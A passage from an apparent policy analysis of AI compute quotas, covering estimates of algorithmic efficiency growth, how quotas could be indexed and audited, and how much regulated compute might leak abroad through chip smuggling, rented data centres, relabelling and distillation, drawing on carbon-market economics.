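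To illustrate, assume that efficiency triples each year when researchers have 100 units of compute, and that the logarithm of its annual growth factor, *a*, is proportional to the square root of their compute. Halving their compute then reduces *a* from 3 to about 2.2. For a target of *G* = 2, the quota would be 100, 66.7 and 54.4 units in the first three years, so the third-year quota would be 22% larger than the 44.4 in the first table. If scarcity instead led developers to find better methods and raised *a* to 4 after the first year, the third-year quota would have to be 33.3. Nobody has measured whether scarcity speeds up algorithmic progress more than it slows it down.

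The answer depends partly on what the quota covers. Christoph's permits would apply only to high-stakes training runs, so developers could shift compute into experiments and improve their algorithms faster. Larsen and Dean's cap would limit experiments too, so a regulator worried about algorithmic progress should prefer it.

Even a broad cap might not slow every kind of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. They note that many past improvements in data are the kind automated researchers could find by trial and error, so AI could speed up this work. Those trials would use compute, but Epoch AI thinks a shortage of compute may hold back progress from data less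 than progress from algorithms that need scale.

### What the current measurements measure

The assumption that *a* = 3 is based on recent progress. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models had become about three times as efficient to train each year since 2012. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the gain was fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Newer figures cover a much wider range, partly because they measure different things.

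| Source | Yearly rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10× (80% range 2–50×) | Best guess for all training, including after pretraining |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | 6× (2–50× across model families) | Compute needed to reach a given capability, mostly in pretraining |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Pretraining, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small experiments |
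| Patel and Han | 1.9× | Public methods and data, 2019–2025, small models |
| Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* | 13× | Cost of using AI to reach a given benchmark score |

The figure for Patel and Han is a new calculation that multiplies their two gains and spreads the result over six years.

After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, developers improve it with further training, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Little public data exists on how much compute this later training uses, which is one reason Epoch AI's range is so wide. For a target of *G* = 2, that range implies anything from a flat quota to a 96% cut every year. At the best guess of 10×, the quota would have to fall by 80% a year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that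 progress could be faster still, though it acknowledges that its data leave out many proprietary models.

The lower estimates also have problems. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from LSTMs trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to models about 100,000 times larger, and they don't test progress after 2023. Patel and Han warn that selecting data carefully may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost all of it.

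Scale also affects which estimate a regulator should use. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP and, a year later, a better one with 3 × 10²⁵. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency appears to have grown 3.3-fold. But if the company had used the new methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old methods could have matched the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain.

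Davidson is asking whether AI could improve itself very quickly on a fixed stock of chips, but a quota raises the same issue. If compute isn't growing, the 2.5-fold figure applies. For *G* = 2, that means cutting the quota by 20% each year, rather than the 40% implied by the 3.3-fold figure. Davidson suspects that the "10x/year" gains cited in the industry come from the first method, but that the difference between the two methods is usually small.

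Roodman and Bye's 13-fold fall is in the cost of using AI, not training it. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly for about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents each. Cheaper chips, smaller models and stronger competition all lower this cost. It falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only about fivefold a year two years later. A regulator that mistook 13 for *a* would cut a training quota by 85% a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate the algorithmic part by comparing only open models, which reduces the effect of competition, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. That leaves a fall of about threefold a year. For an inference quota like Bornstein and Bedi's, such figures are more useful than estimates of training efficiency.

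The newest evidence comes from OpenAI's own records of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. Loss also falls when developers use more compute, so this doesn't show that *a* is seven times higher. One forum writer argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and followed it with larger runs. If so, the recent rate may not last.

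Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Two capability indices don't show the speed-up seen in the loss data, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

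### What happens if the forecast is wrong

Suppose the regulator expects efficiency to triple each year and announces the quotas in the first table, but efficiency actually grows fivefold.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced quota | 100 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 29.6 |
| Intended effective compute | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Actual effective compute | 100 | 333 | 1,111 | 3,704 |
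| Quota that would have met the target | 100 | 40 | 16 | 6.4 |

Effective compute grows 3.3-fold a year instead of doubling as the regulator intended. The error compounds, so after three years developers have 4.6 times the intended amount. If efficiency only doubles each year, the same quota schedule is too strict, and effective compute reaches 237 in the fourth year instead of 800.

| Remedy | What the regulator needs to know | Result if *a* is 5 instead of 3 |
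|---|---|---|
| Pre-announced decline | How fast efficiency will grow for years ahead | 4.6 times the target after three years |
| Yearly index of efficiency | How fast efficiency grew last year | 1.7 times the target in year 2, then back on target |
| Quota set on tested capability | What the leading models can do | A cut once tests show faster progress than planned |

Reducing the quota on a pre-announced schedule lets developers plan their training runs and gives lobbyists few chances to influence it. Such a schedule is a good basis for a quota, but only if the regulator can correct it.

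### Indexing the quota to measured efficiency

An index would work roughly like inflation adjustments for pensions. Each year the regulator would measure how much *A* had grown and recalculate the quota. In the example, the regulator learns during the second year that efficiency has grown fivefold. If it expects that rate to continue, it issues 16 units in the third year to return effective compute to the intended 400. This cuts the quota by 76% in one year, which would be hard on any developer that had already planned a large run.

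A gentler rule would correct only the growth rate and issue 66.7 × 2/5 = 26.7 units in the third year. Effective compute would then double each year, as intended, but stay permanently 67% above the target. The regulator could also spread the larger cut over two or three years. In all these cases, developers will already have trained some models that the regulator meant to prevent, and a smaller quota later doesn't remove them.

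Measured algorithmic progress can depend heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that use "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the model for each word. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary Transformers. A regulator trying to hold effective compute constant would therefore cut the quota by 39% a year if the baseline were LSTMs, but leave it unchanged if it were Transformers. To avoid this problem, the index should compare this year's best methods with last year's, at the amount of compute that the quota allows.

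Developers hold most of the information needed to measure how much algorithms have improved. The regulator could ask each developer to train a test model to a set level of performance every year and report the FLOP used. But tests on small models would miss gains that appear only at scale, and a developer could leave out its best methods to keep the quota high. Auditors with access to the developer's records would be more likely to notice the omission than a regulator that saw only the reported FLOP.

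The regulator could go further and measure allowances in effective compute instead of FLOP. A developer would then owe allowances for the compute a fixed reference method would need to match its model. In the earlier example, the developer that cut its run from 10 units to 8 would still owe 10 allowances. It would save $2 million on chips and electricity but nothing on quota, so the quota would no longer add to its reward for finding better algorithms. Saved allowances would also lose value automatically as methods improved, because each would cover fewer FLOP. However, the regulator would need a separate estimate for every developer, and each developer would have a much stronger reason to understate its efficiency than under an industry-wide index. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw training compute, but much harder to measure.

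### Setting the quota on capability

A regulator could avoid estimating *A* by testing what models can do. Tests detect progress whether it comes from algorithms, data, reinforcement learning or more compute. But the results arrive only after a developer has trained the model, and developers can train models to do badly on the tests.

Pretraining loss might be harder to manipulate and easier to predict. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that AI companies should use it as a shared measure (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), companies under this proposal would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross each limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Better algorithms wouldn't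 loosen such a limit, because a developer would reach the same loss sooner but still have to stop there.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems, and would use the waiting time to find better training methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies divide text into units differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. A limit on loss would therefore need to be combined with capability tests and a cap on the compute used for reinforcement learning.

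The most practical arrangement for a compute quota is to use all three remedies, with the published schedule setting the default, the index correcting it once a year, and a worrying capability result triggering an immediate cut. The regulator should also base the schedule on a fairly high value of *a*, because an overestimate is easier to correct than an underestimate. If it assumes 5 and the truth is 3, effective compute grows by only 20% a year and developers lose a good deal of valuable work, but the regulator can issue more quota at the next review. If it assumes 3 and the truth is 5, it can't take back the models that developers have already trained.

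## How could compute use be measured, and how much would escape?

A regulator could measure a large developer's total compute fairly well, because the chips are physical and the company can log every job that runs on them. Checking what the compute was used for is harder, and finding compute the developer never declared is harder still. Nobody has estimated the leakage rate of a compute quota, meaning the share of a cut in regulated use that reappears as unregulated use. The closest evidence comes from American export controls on AI chips, which Chinese companies have partly offset by smuggling chips and renting data centres abroad.

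### What the regulator needs

Large developers use several kinds of chip, so a quota needs an exchange rate between them. Analysts usually convert each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, counts 50,000 mostly recent Nvidia chips as about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

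Peak speed sets only an upper limit on how much computation chips perform. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s could do about 5 × 10²⁵ 8-bit operations at full speed, 2 × 10²⁵ at 40% of full speed and 10²⁵ at 20%. A regulator could base quotas on capacity, which it can check by counting chips, or on operations performed, which means relying on the developer's own records. Using capacity is cruder but harder to cheat. It also rewards developers for keeping their chips busier, so the same quota would allow more computation over time.

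If a quota exempts some uses of compute, it must define them. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, acknowledge that the simplest robust rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but they exempt some uses so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety and outsiders keep access to the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and product development if auditors find the definitions too hard to apply.

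Compute use is harder to verify than carbon emissions. A tonne of a given fuel contains a known amount of carbon, so a verifier can check a power station's emissions against its fuel purchases. Electricity bills give only a rough check on compute, because newer chips do more work per unit of electricity, and a chip draws power whether it is training a model or running one for customers. Rules based on compute therefore need their own accounting standards, as *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues.

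In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor has to check that the compute it can see went where the company says, and make sure that the company isn't using any compute the auditor can't see.

The penalty has to allow for cheating that nobody catches. If a developer gains *G* by using compute without allowances, and the regulator catches it with probability π, a penalty of *F* deters it only if

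π*F* > *G*.

Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about 25% of smuggled chips, but thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. To deter smuggling, the penalty would have to be more than four times the gain if the detection rate is 25%, and more than ten times if it is 10%. A leading model may be worth far more than the allowances required to train it, so a fine set as a multiple of the allowance price could easily be too small.

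### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed plan for records and audits. Larsen and Dean published it in November 2026, alongside their proposal for a 15% cap on research compute. It has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the GPU-hours used, the type of chip, the time and who started it. Research jobs also carry their code and datasets, and pointers to any further jobs or AI agents they launch. When the company runs a finished model, the log records which model it was, how much text it processed and whether the results feed into training.
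2. The company converts all GPU-hours to one unit and sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, using both AI classifiers and staff. It also estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. The company publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks. It includes its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes about 30 non-capabilities projects, which it picks at random in proportion to their compute.
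4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

In their example, 64% of the company's compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. Another 7% is idle, 4% runs classifiers that detect misuse, and 4% goes to research with little effect on capabilities. The last 2% serves customers but also produces data that the company trains on, so it counts as capabilities work, which raises the capabilities total to 66%.

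The random sample can catch mislabelling even when it is rare. Suppose 10% of the compute labelled as non-capabilities research is really capabilities work. A sample of 30 projects then has a 96% chance of including at least one that is mislabelled. If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance is 45% in any one report and close to 100% over a year of fortnightly reports. But this assumes that the auditor can recognise a mislabelled project, and a company that wanted to mislead would write its project descriptions to make that hard.

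Larsen and Dean don't think the basic version is good enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. The importance of that error depends on what the 6% is a share of. If it is a share of the company's total compute, a company that reports using 15% for research could be using 21%, which is 40% over a 15% cap. If it is a share of the reported research compute, the true figure would be at most 15.9%. In both cases the 6% rests on argument, and nobody appears to have tested the method on a company that was trying to defeat it.

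They also expect some errors even without deliberate lying. Staff under pressure might use another firm's compute or label a borderline project in whichever way is convenient. Companies should therefore state explicitly that they do neither, preferably in a document such as a financial filing, where false statements carry legal liability.

### What companies and auditors have tried

Anthropic has published a small disclosure of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures for tracking AI progress. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers only one week and is Anthropic's own, though the company plans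 to have evaluators from several outside organisations check such figures.

Anthropic's stock market filing covers a longer period and carries more legal risk. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and an estimated less than a third on serving customers (Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). These figures are in dollars, not GPU-hours, and a quota would need a finer breakdown than research versus customers. Still, a company that can separate these uses for investors could report a similar split to a regulator.

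Even basic facts about individual models are often not public. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) calls on AI companies to publish each model's training compute, which they already know and could release right away.

Technical checks are at an earlier stage. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, it is or soon will be possible to verify how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is, and how it is divided between training and inference. The Board lists human audits, tamper-resistant software records, checks built into hardware and whistleblower protection as ways to do this. Optimistic experts think the hardware could reach production at scale with tens of millions of dollars and two years of work, while pessimistic ones think this is impossible. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*,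 judges that the tools aren't ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

These tools matter most between countries that don't trust each other. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design for that case. Devices tap the data centre's network, and an isolated system checks the computations and releases only an agreed summary. A national regulator overseeing domestic companies can also demand records, interview staff and prosecute liars, as tax authorities do. It could start with ordinary audits and add hardware later.

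### How much carbon markets leak

Estimates of carbon leakage vary with the method and the industry. *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) combined 25 studies, most of them based on simulations, and found that leakage typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. *Revisiting carbon leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2024) used past changes in energy prices to estimate leakage of about 25% for the average country, with higher rates for small, open economies.

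Estimates from actual markets have been both lower and higher. *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence of leakage, though allowances were cheap at the time and exposed industries got many of them free. *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) studied a carbon market for power stations in the north-eastern United States and found that around half of the emissions cut there reappeared in neighbouring states, where gas-fired plants generated more.

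The 14% and 25% figures are unreliable forecasts for compute, because a steel company needs years to build a plant abroad, while a developer can send a computing job to any country where it can rent chips. Compute is more like electricity in that respect, so the figure of around half may be the better guide. But leakage could also be lower, because far fewer companies make advanced chips than burn coal, and governments can block chip exports in a way they have never tried with coal. The harm from leaked compute also depends on who gets it, which could be a careless developer or one too far behind to build anything dangerous.

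### Moving to other countries

Developers will want to compute abroad if a quota makes computing at home more expensive. Nobody has estimated how many would, because no country has imposed such a quota, but Chinese companies have shown that computing abroad is practical. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips accessed remotely in Southeast Asia, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). They went there because export controls kept the chips out of China, but a developer short of quota could do the same.

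The simplest defence is to require allowances for all of a company's compute, wherever the chips are. To escape the requirement, the company would have to move its headquarters and staff, or leave the work to a foreign rival. Europe has addressed the same problem for carbon by giving free allowances to industries exposed to foreign competition and, since 2026, by charging for the carbon emitted in making certain imports. The equivalent of that import charge for compute would be to require allowances for any model sold in the country, including those trained elsewhere.

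Compute can also leak without anyone moving. When a carbon policy reduces demand for coal and oil, their world price falls and other countries burn more. A quota that led developers to buy fewer chips would likewise make chips cheaper for everyone else. Suppose that for each $1 fall in the price of a chip, buyers outside the quota want *d* more chips and factories make *s* fewer. The price falls until these two responses together absorb the chips that the regulated developers gave up, so the share that goes to unregulated buyers is

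*d*/(*d* + *s*).

If *d* and *s* are equal, the share is 50%. If factories are selling every chip they can make, *s* is close to zero and nearly every chip goes to someone else. This is a new calculation, and nobody has measured *d* or *s* for AI chips. It also includes chips put to uses that do little harm, such as a bank answering customers' questions. A cap on the share of compute used for research would mostly avoid the problem, because developers could keep their chips and use them to serve customers.

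### Smuggled chips and rented data centres

Export controls are the closest thing to a compute quota that anyone has enforced, and smuggling has undermined them. Epoch AI estimated how much compute was smuggled in two ways. The first took indictments and press reports about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, giving about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each handles, giving about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000.

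Other researchers have used different evidence. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, measured the chips by the power they need. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify several routes, including purchases by universities, but says the resulting count understates the volume.

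Rented compute is harder to measure because cloud providers don't publish how much compute Chinese customers use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only set very wide bounds on the amount.

| Source | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Juniewicz | Servers that China recorded as imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, minus those Malaysia recorded as exports | $3.2 billion |
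| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | More than 1.5 gigawatts |
| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | Compute that Chinese companies could be renting from cloud providers | 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents |
| ChinaTalk | China's total AI compute, including rented Western compute | 2.7 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents |

ChinaTalk's totals are too small to include anything close to 9 million rented H100-equivalents. It got 2.7 million by adding up chip supplies and 2.8 million by adding up the work Chinese companies need chips for, although the second figure involves a lot of guesswork. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

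To calculate a leakage rate, we would need to compare smuggled chips with the number the controls kept out, rather than with China's total compute. That number depends on what China would have bought without the controls. Smuggling of 660,000 H100-equivalents would offset 33% of a 2 million cut in legal supplies, or 13% of a 5 million cut. Epoch AI's upper figure of 1.6 million would raise these rates to 80% and 32%. Rented compute would add to the leakage.

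The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents chips to Chinese firms, shows how hard it is even to count chips. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of them when it audited the company in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. A regulator shouldn't rely on a single inspection, since even the manufacturer needed repeated visits to find the chips.

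Renting compute to Chinese companies was generally legal until an American rule restricting it took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for chips that they know will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for many chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

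"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in the AI Diffusion Rule, or about 760 H100s. Running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of top speed, these chips could do just under 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, about a hundredth of what it takes to train a leading model. The threshold is therefore strict, and linked data centres count together. Enforcement depends on what exporters know about the eventual users, so ChinaTalk argues for requiring cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much computing those customers use.

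It is too early to measure the rule's effect. Unnamed sources cited by The Business Times say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access to rented chips entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If that is right, a good deal of Moonshot's progress has depended on rented chips.

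The best environmental comparison is with refrigerant gases, which people smuggle, unlike carbon dioxide. The EU limits imports of hydrofluorocarbons with quotas. In *Europe's Most Chilling Crime* (2021), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated illegal imports at perhaps 20% to 30% of legal trade. Quotas on a valuable physical good create a temptation to smuggle wherever the good is cheaper outside the system.

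Cloud companies could serve as a checkpoint for a compute quota. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a model in which developers would notify an authority before a large training run, and the cloud provider would confirm the notification before granting access. But a developer could rent compute from a provider in a country that hadn't joined the scheme.

### Relabelling training as something else

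If training needs allowances and inference doesn't, developers gain by describing training as inference. Some mislabeling would be unintentional. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model writes many answers so that training can reward the good ones. Writing them is technically inference, but its purpose is to improve the model, so Larsen and Dean count it as capabilities work.

Technical checks could help auditors distinguish training from inference. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the field hopes to provide proof, for example, that compute is "only being used for inference and not training". The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that meters added to existing data centres could record how much power chips use and how they communicate, but not what they compute. These records would often be enough to spot a conventional training run, because its chips constantly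 exchange data, while chips that answer separate requests exchange less. They would be less useful for detecting reinforcement learning, much of which looks like ordinary inference from outside.

No estimate exists of how much compute developers would relabel, but even a little relabelling would substantially weaken a cap. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that hid a tenth of its capabilities research would hide 6.4% of its total compute, which is over two-fifths of what a 15% cap would allow.

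California's carbon market has a similar problem, known as resource shuffling. The state charges for the emissions from imported electricity, so a supplier can assign its cleaner power to California and sell its dirtier power elsewhere. California's recorded emissions then fall, even though the power stations run as before. The state bans the practice but has struggled to distinguish it from ordinary changes in trade. A compute regulator would have similar trouble distinguishing evasion from a developer's real shift of chips from research to serving customers.

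### Runs below a threshold

An exemption for small models encourages developers to keep their runs small. The regulator may want this, if small models are much less dangerous. But small runs become a form of leakage when a developer learns from many of them how to build a better large model later. Lifland warns that delaying large training runs while software research continues creates a "software overhang", a store of unused improvements that could lead to a sudden jump once a large run goes ahead.

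Nobody has estimated how much training would shift below a threshold, and most of the public figures needed for an estimate are missing because many developers don't disclose the compute behind each model. There is a lot of room for such a shift, since Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024.

Europe's carbon market exempts combustion sites with less than 20 megawatts of capacity. It adds up the capacity of all the units at a site so that an operator can't qualify by replacing one large boiler with several small ones. An exemption for compute should likewise depend on a developer's total compute use, including that of subsidiaries and partners, rather than on the size of each run.

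### Distillation

By distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, a developer can acquire some of the abilities of a model that took 10²⁷ FLOP to train while using a small fraction of that compute. A quota would count the full 10²⁷ FLOP against the original developer but only the much smaller run against the imitator, if it covered the imitator at all. Dangerous capabilities might therefore spread to developers who lacked the allowances to create them, even if total compute stayed within the cap.

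In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). No reliable estimate exists of how much distillation helped them. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one unnamed American official says Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Neither account is neutral, because American officials are arguing for tighter controls and Chinese developers have reputations to protect.

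When a carbon price leads firms to invent cleaner technology, other countries can copy it and cut their own emissions, which lowers leakage and can even make it negative. Copying an AI model also spreads its benefits, but it spreads any dangers the quota was meant to contain as well.

Slower leaders leave imitators less to copy, as Lifland and colleagues point out about China. This at least limits distillation, but it doesn't limit the use of smuggled or rented chips.

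### How fast capabilities spread

How far downloadable models lag behind closed ones is indirect evidence about all these channels together. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October.

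These lags don't measure leakage rates, because open developers catch up partly through their own research, published papers and legally bought chips, and they would do some of that under any quota. The three-month lag on general benchmarks may also make open developers look closer than they are, since developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests. The larger gap in cybersecurity is a reason to suspect this.

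If Kimi's developers can keep advancing without help, a quota that held American companies back by more than their three-month lead would put a Chinese model in front. If Kimi's developers depend on distillation and rented American chips, the quota would slow them down too.

The United States is now restricting Chinese developers' access to both American models and American chips, so the next year should provide some evidence of how much that access matters. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. If the lag does grow that much, Chinese developers probably depended heavily on that access. But because both restrictions are tightening at about the same time, it will be hard to tell which one caused the lag to grow.

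## How should the schedule change if some compute use escapes?

If some compute use escapes the rules, a regulator that weighs cost against harm should usually set a looser quota, because each unit it cuts prevents less harm. A regulator that has promised a fixed cut needs a tighter quota to make up for the leakage. But when compute use grows as fast as it has in AI, even modest leakage soon makes the target impossible to meet with any quota, and reducing leakage then does more good than tightening the quota further.

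### The best price when regulation is incomplete

*Should a carbon tax be differentiated across sectors?* (Hoel, 1996) considers countries that tax carbon while others don't. A high tax on goods that cross borders reduces production at home, but producers abroad make up much of the difference. Ritz (2021) summarises the result in *Global carbon price asymmetry*. The taxing countries should tax these sectors less, unless they can also use tariffs. Economists call such a policy second-best because it is the best one available to a regulator that can't reach every polluter.

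The rule for compute follows from what happens when developers cut one unit. Let *D*′ be the harm that one more regulated unit does, ℓ the leakage rate, and *m* the harm of an escaped unit relative to a regulated one. The cut avoids harm of *D*′, but ℓ units reappear elsewhere and each does *mD*′ of harm. Cutting is worthwhile until its cost, which equals the quota price *p*, reaches the net gain:

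*p* = *D*′(1 − *m*ℓ).

In *Pollution Taxes and Clean Subsidies in an Open Economy*, Kay (2025) derives the same rule for a carbon tax used alone, with *m* included in the leakage rate. In the new example below, *D*′ is $100, ℓ is 0.3, and each unit costs developers $2 more to cut than the one before.

| Relative harm *m* | Best price | Best cut in regulated use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $85 | 42.5 units |
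| 1 | $70 | 35 units |
| 2 | $40 | 20 units |
| 4 | −$20 | None |

Without leakage, the best cut would be 50 units. When *m* is 4, cutting a unit avoids $100 of harm but causes $120 of harm elsewhere, so any tightening increases total harm. Fowlie similarly finds in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* that partial regulation can raise total emissions when the unregulated producers are dirtier. In Kay's model, the government should in such cases subsidise its own polluters so that they take business from dirtier ones abroad.

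This is a formal version of the argument that careful AI developers should race ahead to stop careless ones from winning. With 30% leakage, the argument holds only if a unit of escaped compute does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a regulated unit. That could be true if the compute goes to a capable developer that skips safety tests, but it is unlikely if the compute is scattered among developers too far behind to build anything dangerous.

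The rule should use the leakage from the next unit cut, which may differ from the average. If the first cuts leak 10% and the latest ones leak 50%, the best price for *m* = 1 is $50, even if the average leakage is 30%. The regulator should also average the product *m*ℓ across the cases it thinks possible, rather than multiply the average *m* by the average ℓ. Suppose it thinks two cases are equally likely: ℓ = 0.1 with *m* = 1, or ℓ = 0.5 with *m* = 3. Multiplying the averages, 0.3 and 2, gives a price of $40, but the average of *m*ℓ is 0.8, so the right price is $20. If the developers most able to escape are also the most careless, estimating *m* and ℓ separately gives too high a price.

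Leakage can be very high when firms compete for the same customers. In Ritz's model, outside rivals replace a share *n*/(*n* + θ) of the output that regulated firms give up, where *n* is the number of rivals. The parameter θ is close to 0 when competition is fierce and equals 1 in the standard model of a few large firms. With three rivals and θ = 0.5, the rivals replace 86% of the lost output. If the regulated firms emit 10% less per unit of output than their rivals, the rivals' extra emissions offset 95% of the regulated firms' cut. In Ritz's example, the best carbon price for the cleaner country is then zero, partly because firms with market power already produce too little.

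Ritz warns against reading too much into this result, which comes from a very simple model. The model also assumes that rivals can expand without their costs rising, whereas AI developers abroad would need chips that are scarce and often restricted. Leakage of 86% is therefore hard to believe for compute now, but it would be more plausible if chips became plentiful.

### Leakage in the constant-price model

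Aïd and Biagini found that a constant allowance price is the cheapest way to achieve a given expected cut. Their model has no leakage, so the extension here is new. Firms' apparent abatement is still η(*P* − *h*), where η is their flexibility and *h* is the cost of the first unit cut. If a share ℓ of this abatement merely moves emissions elsewhere, a true cut of *R* a year requires (1 − ℓ)η(*P* − *h*) = *R*, or

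*P* = *h* + *R*/((1 − ℓ)η).

In the earlier five-year carbon example with inflexible firms (η = 10⁶), each sector had to cut 66.7 million tonnes a year and the price was €91.67. With 30% leakage, each sector must appear to cut 95.2 million tonnes, and the price rises to €120.24. Abatement costs rise by 78%, from €117 billion to €207 billion over the five years.

The price should still be constant if ℓ is constant. The true cut remains proportional to firms' effort, so the target fixes the average price, and varying the price around that average only adds to the cost.

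Leakage raises the price here because the regulator must deliver a fixed true cut, which leakage makes more expensive. It lowers the price under the second-best rule because that regulator can accept a smaller cut when further cuts would cost more than the harm they prevent. At the second-best price of $70, with *m* = 1, each unit of true reduction costs $70/0.7 = $100, which equals the harm it prevents. The last units needed to meet the original target would cost more than that.

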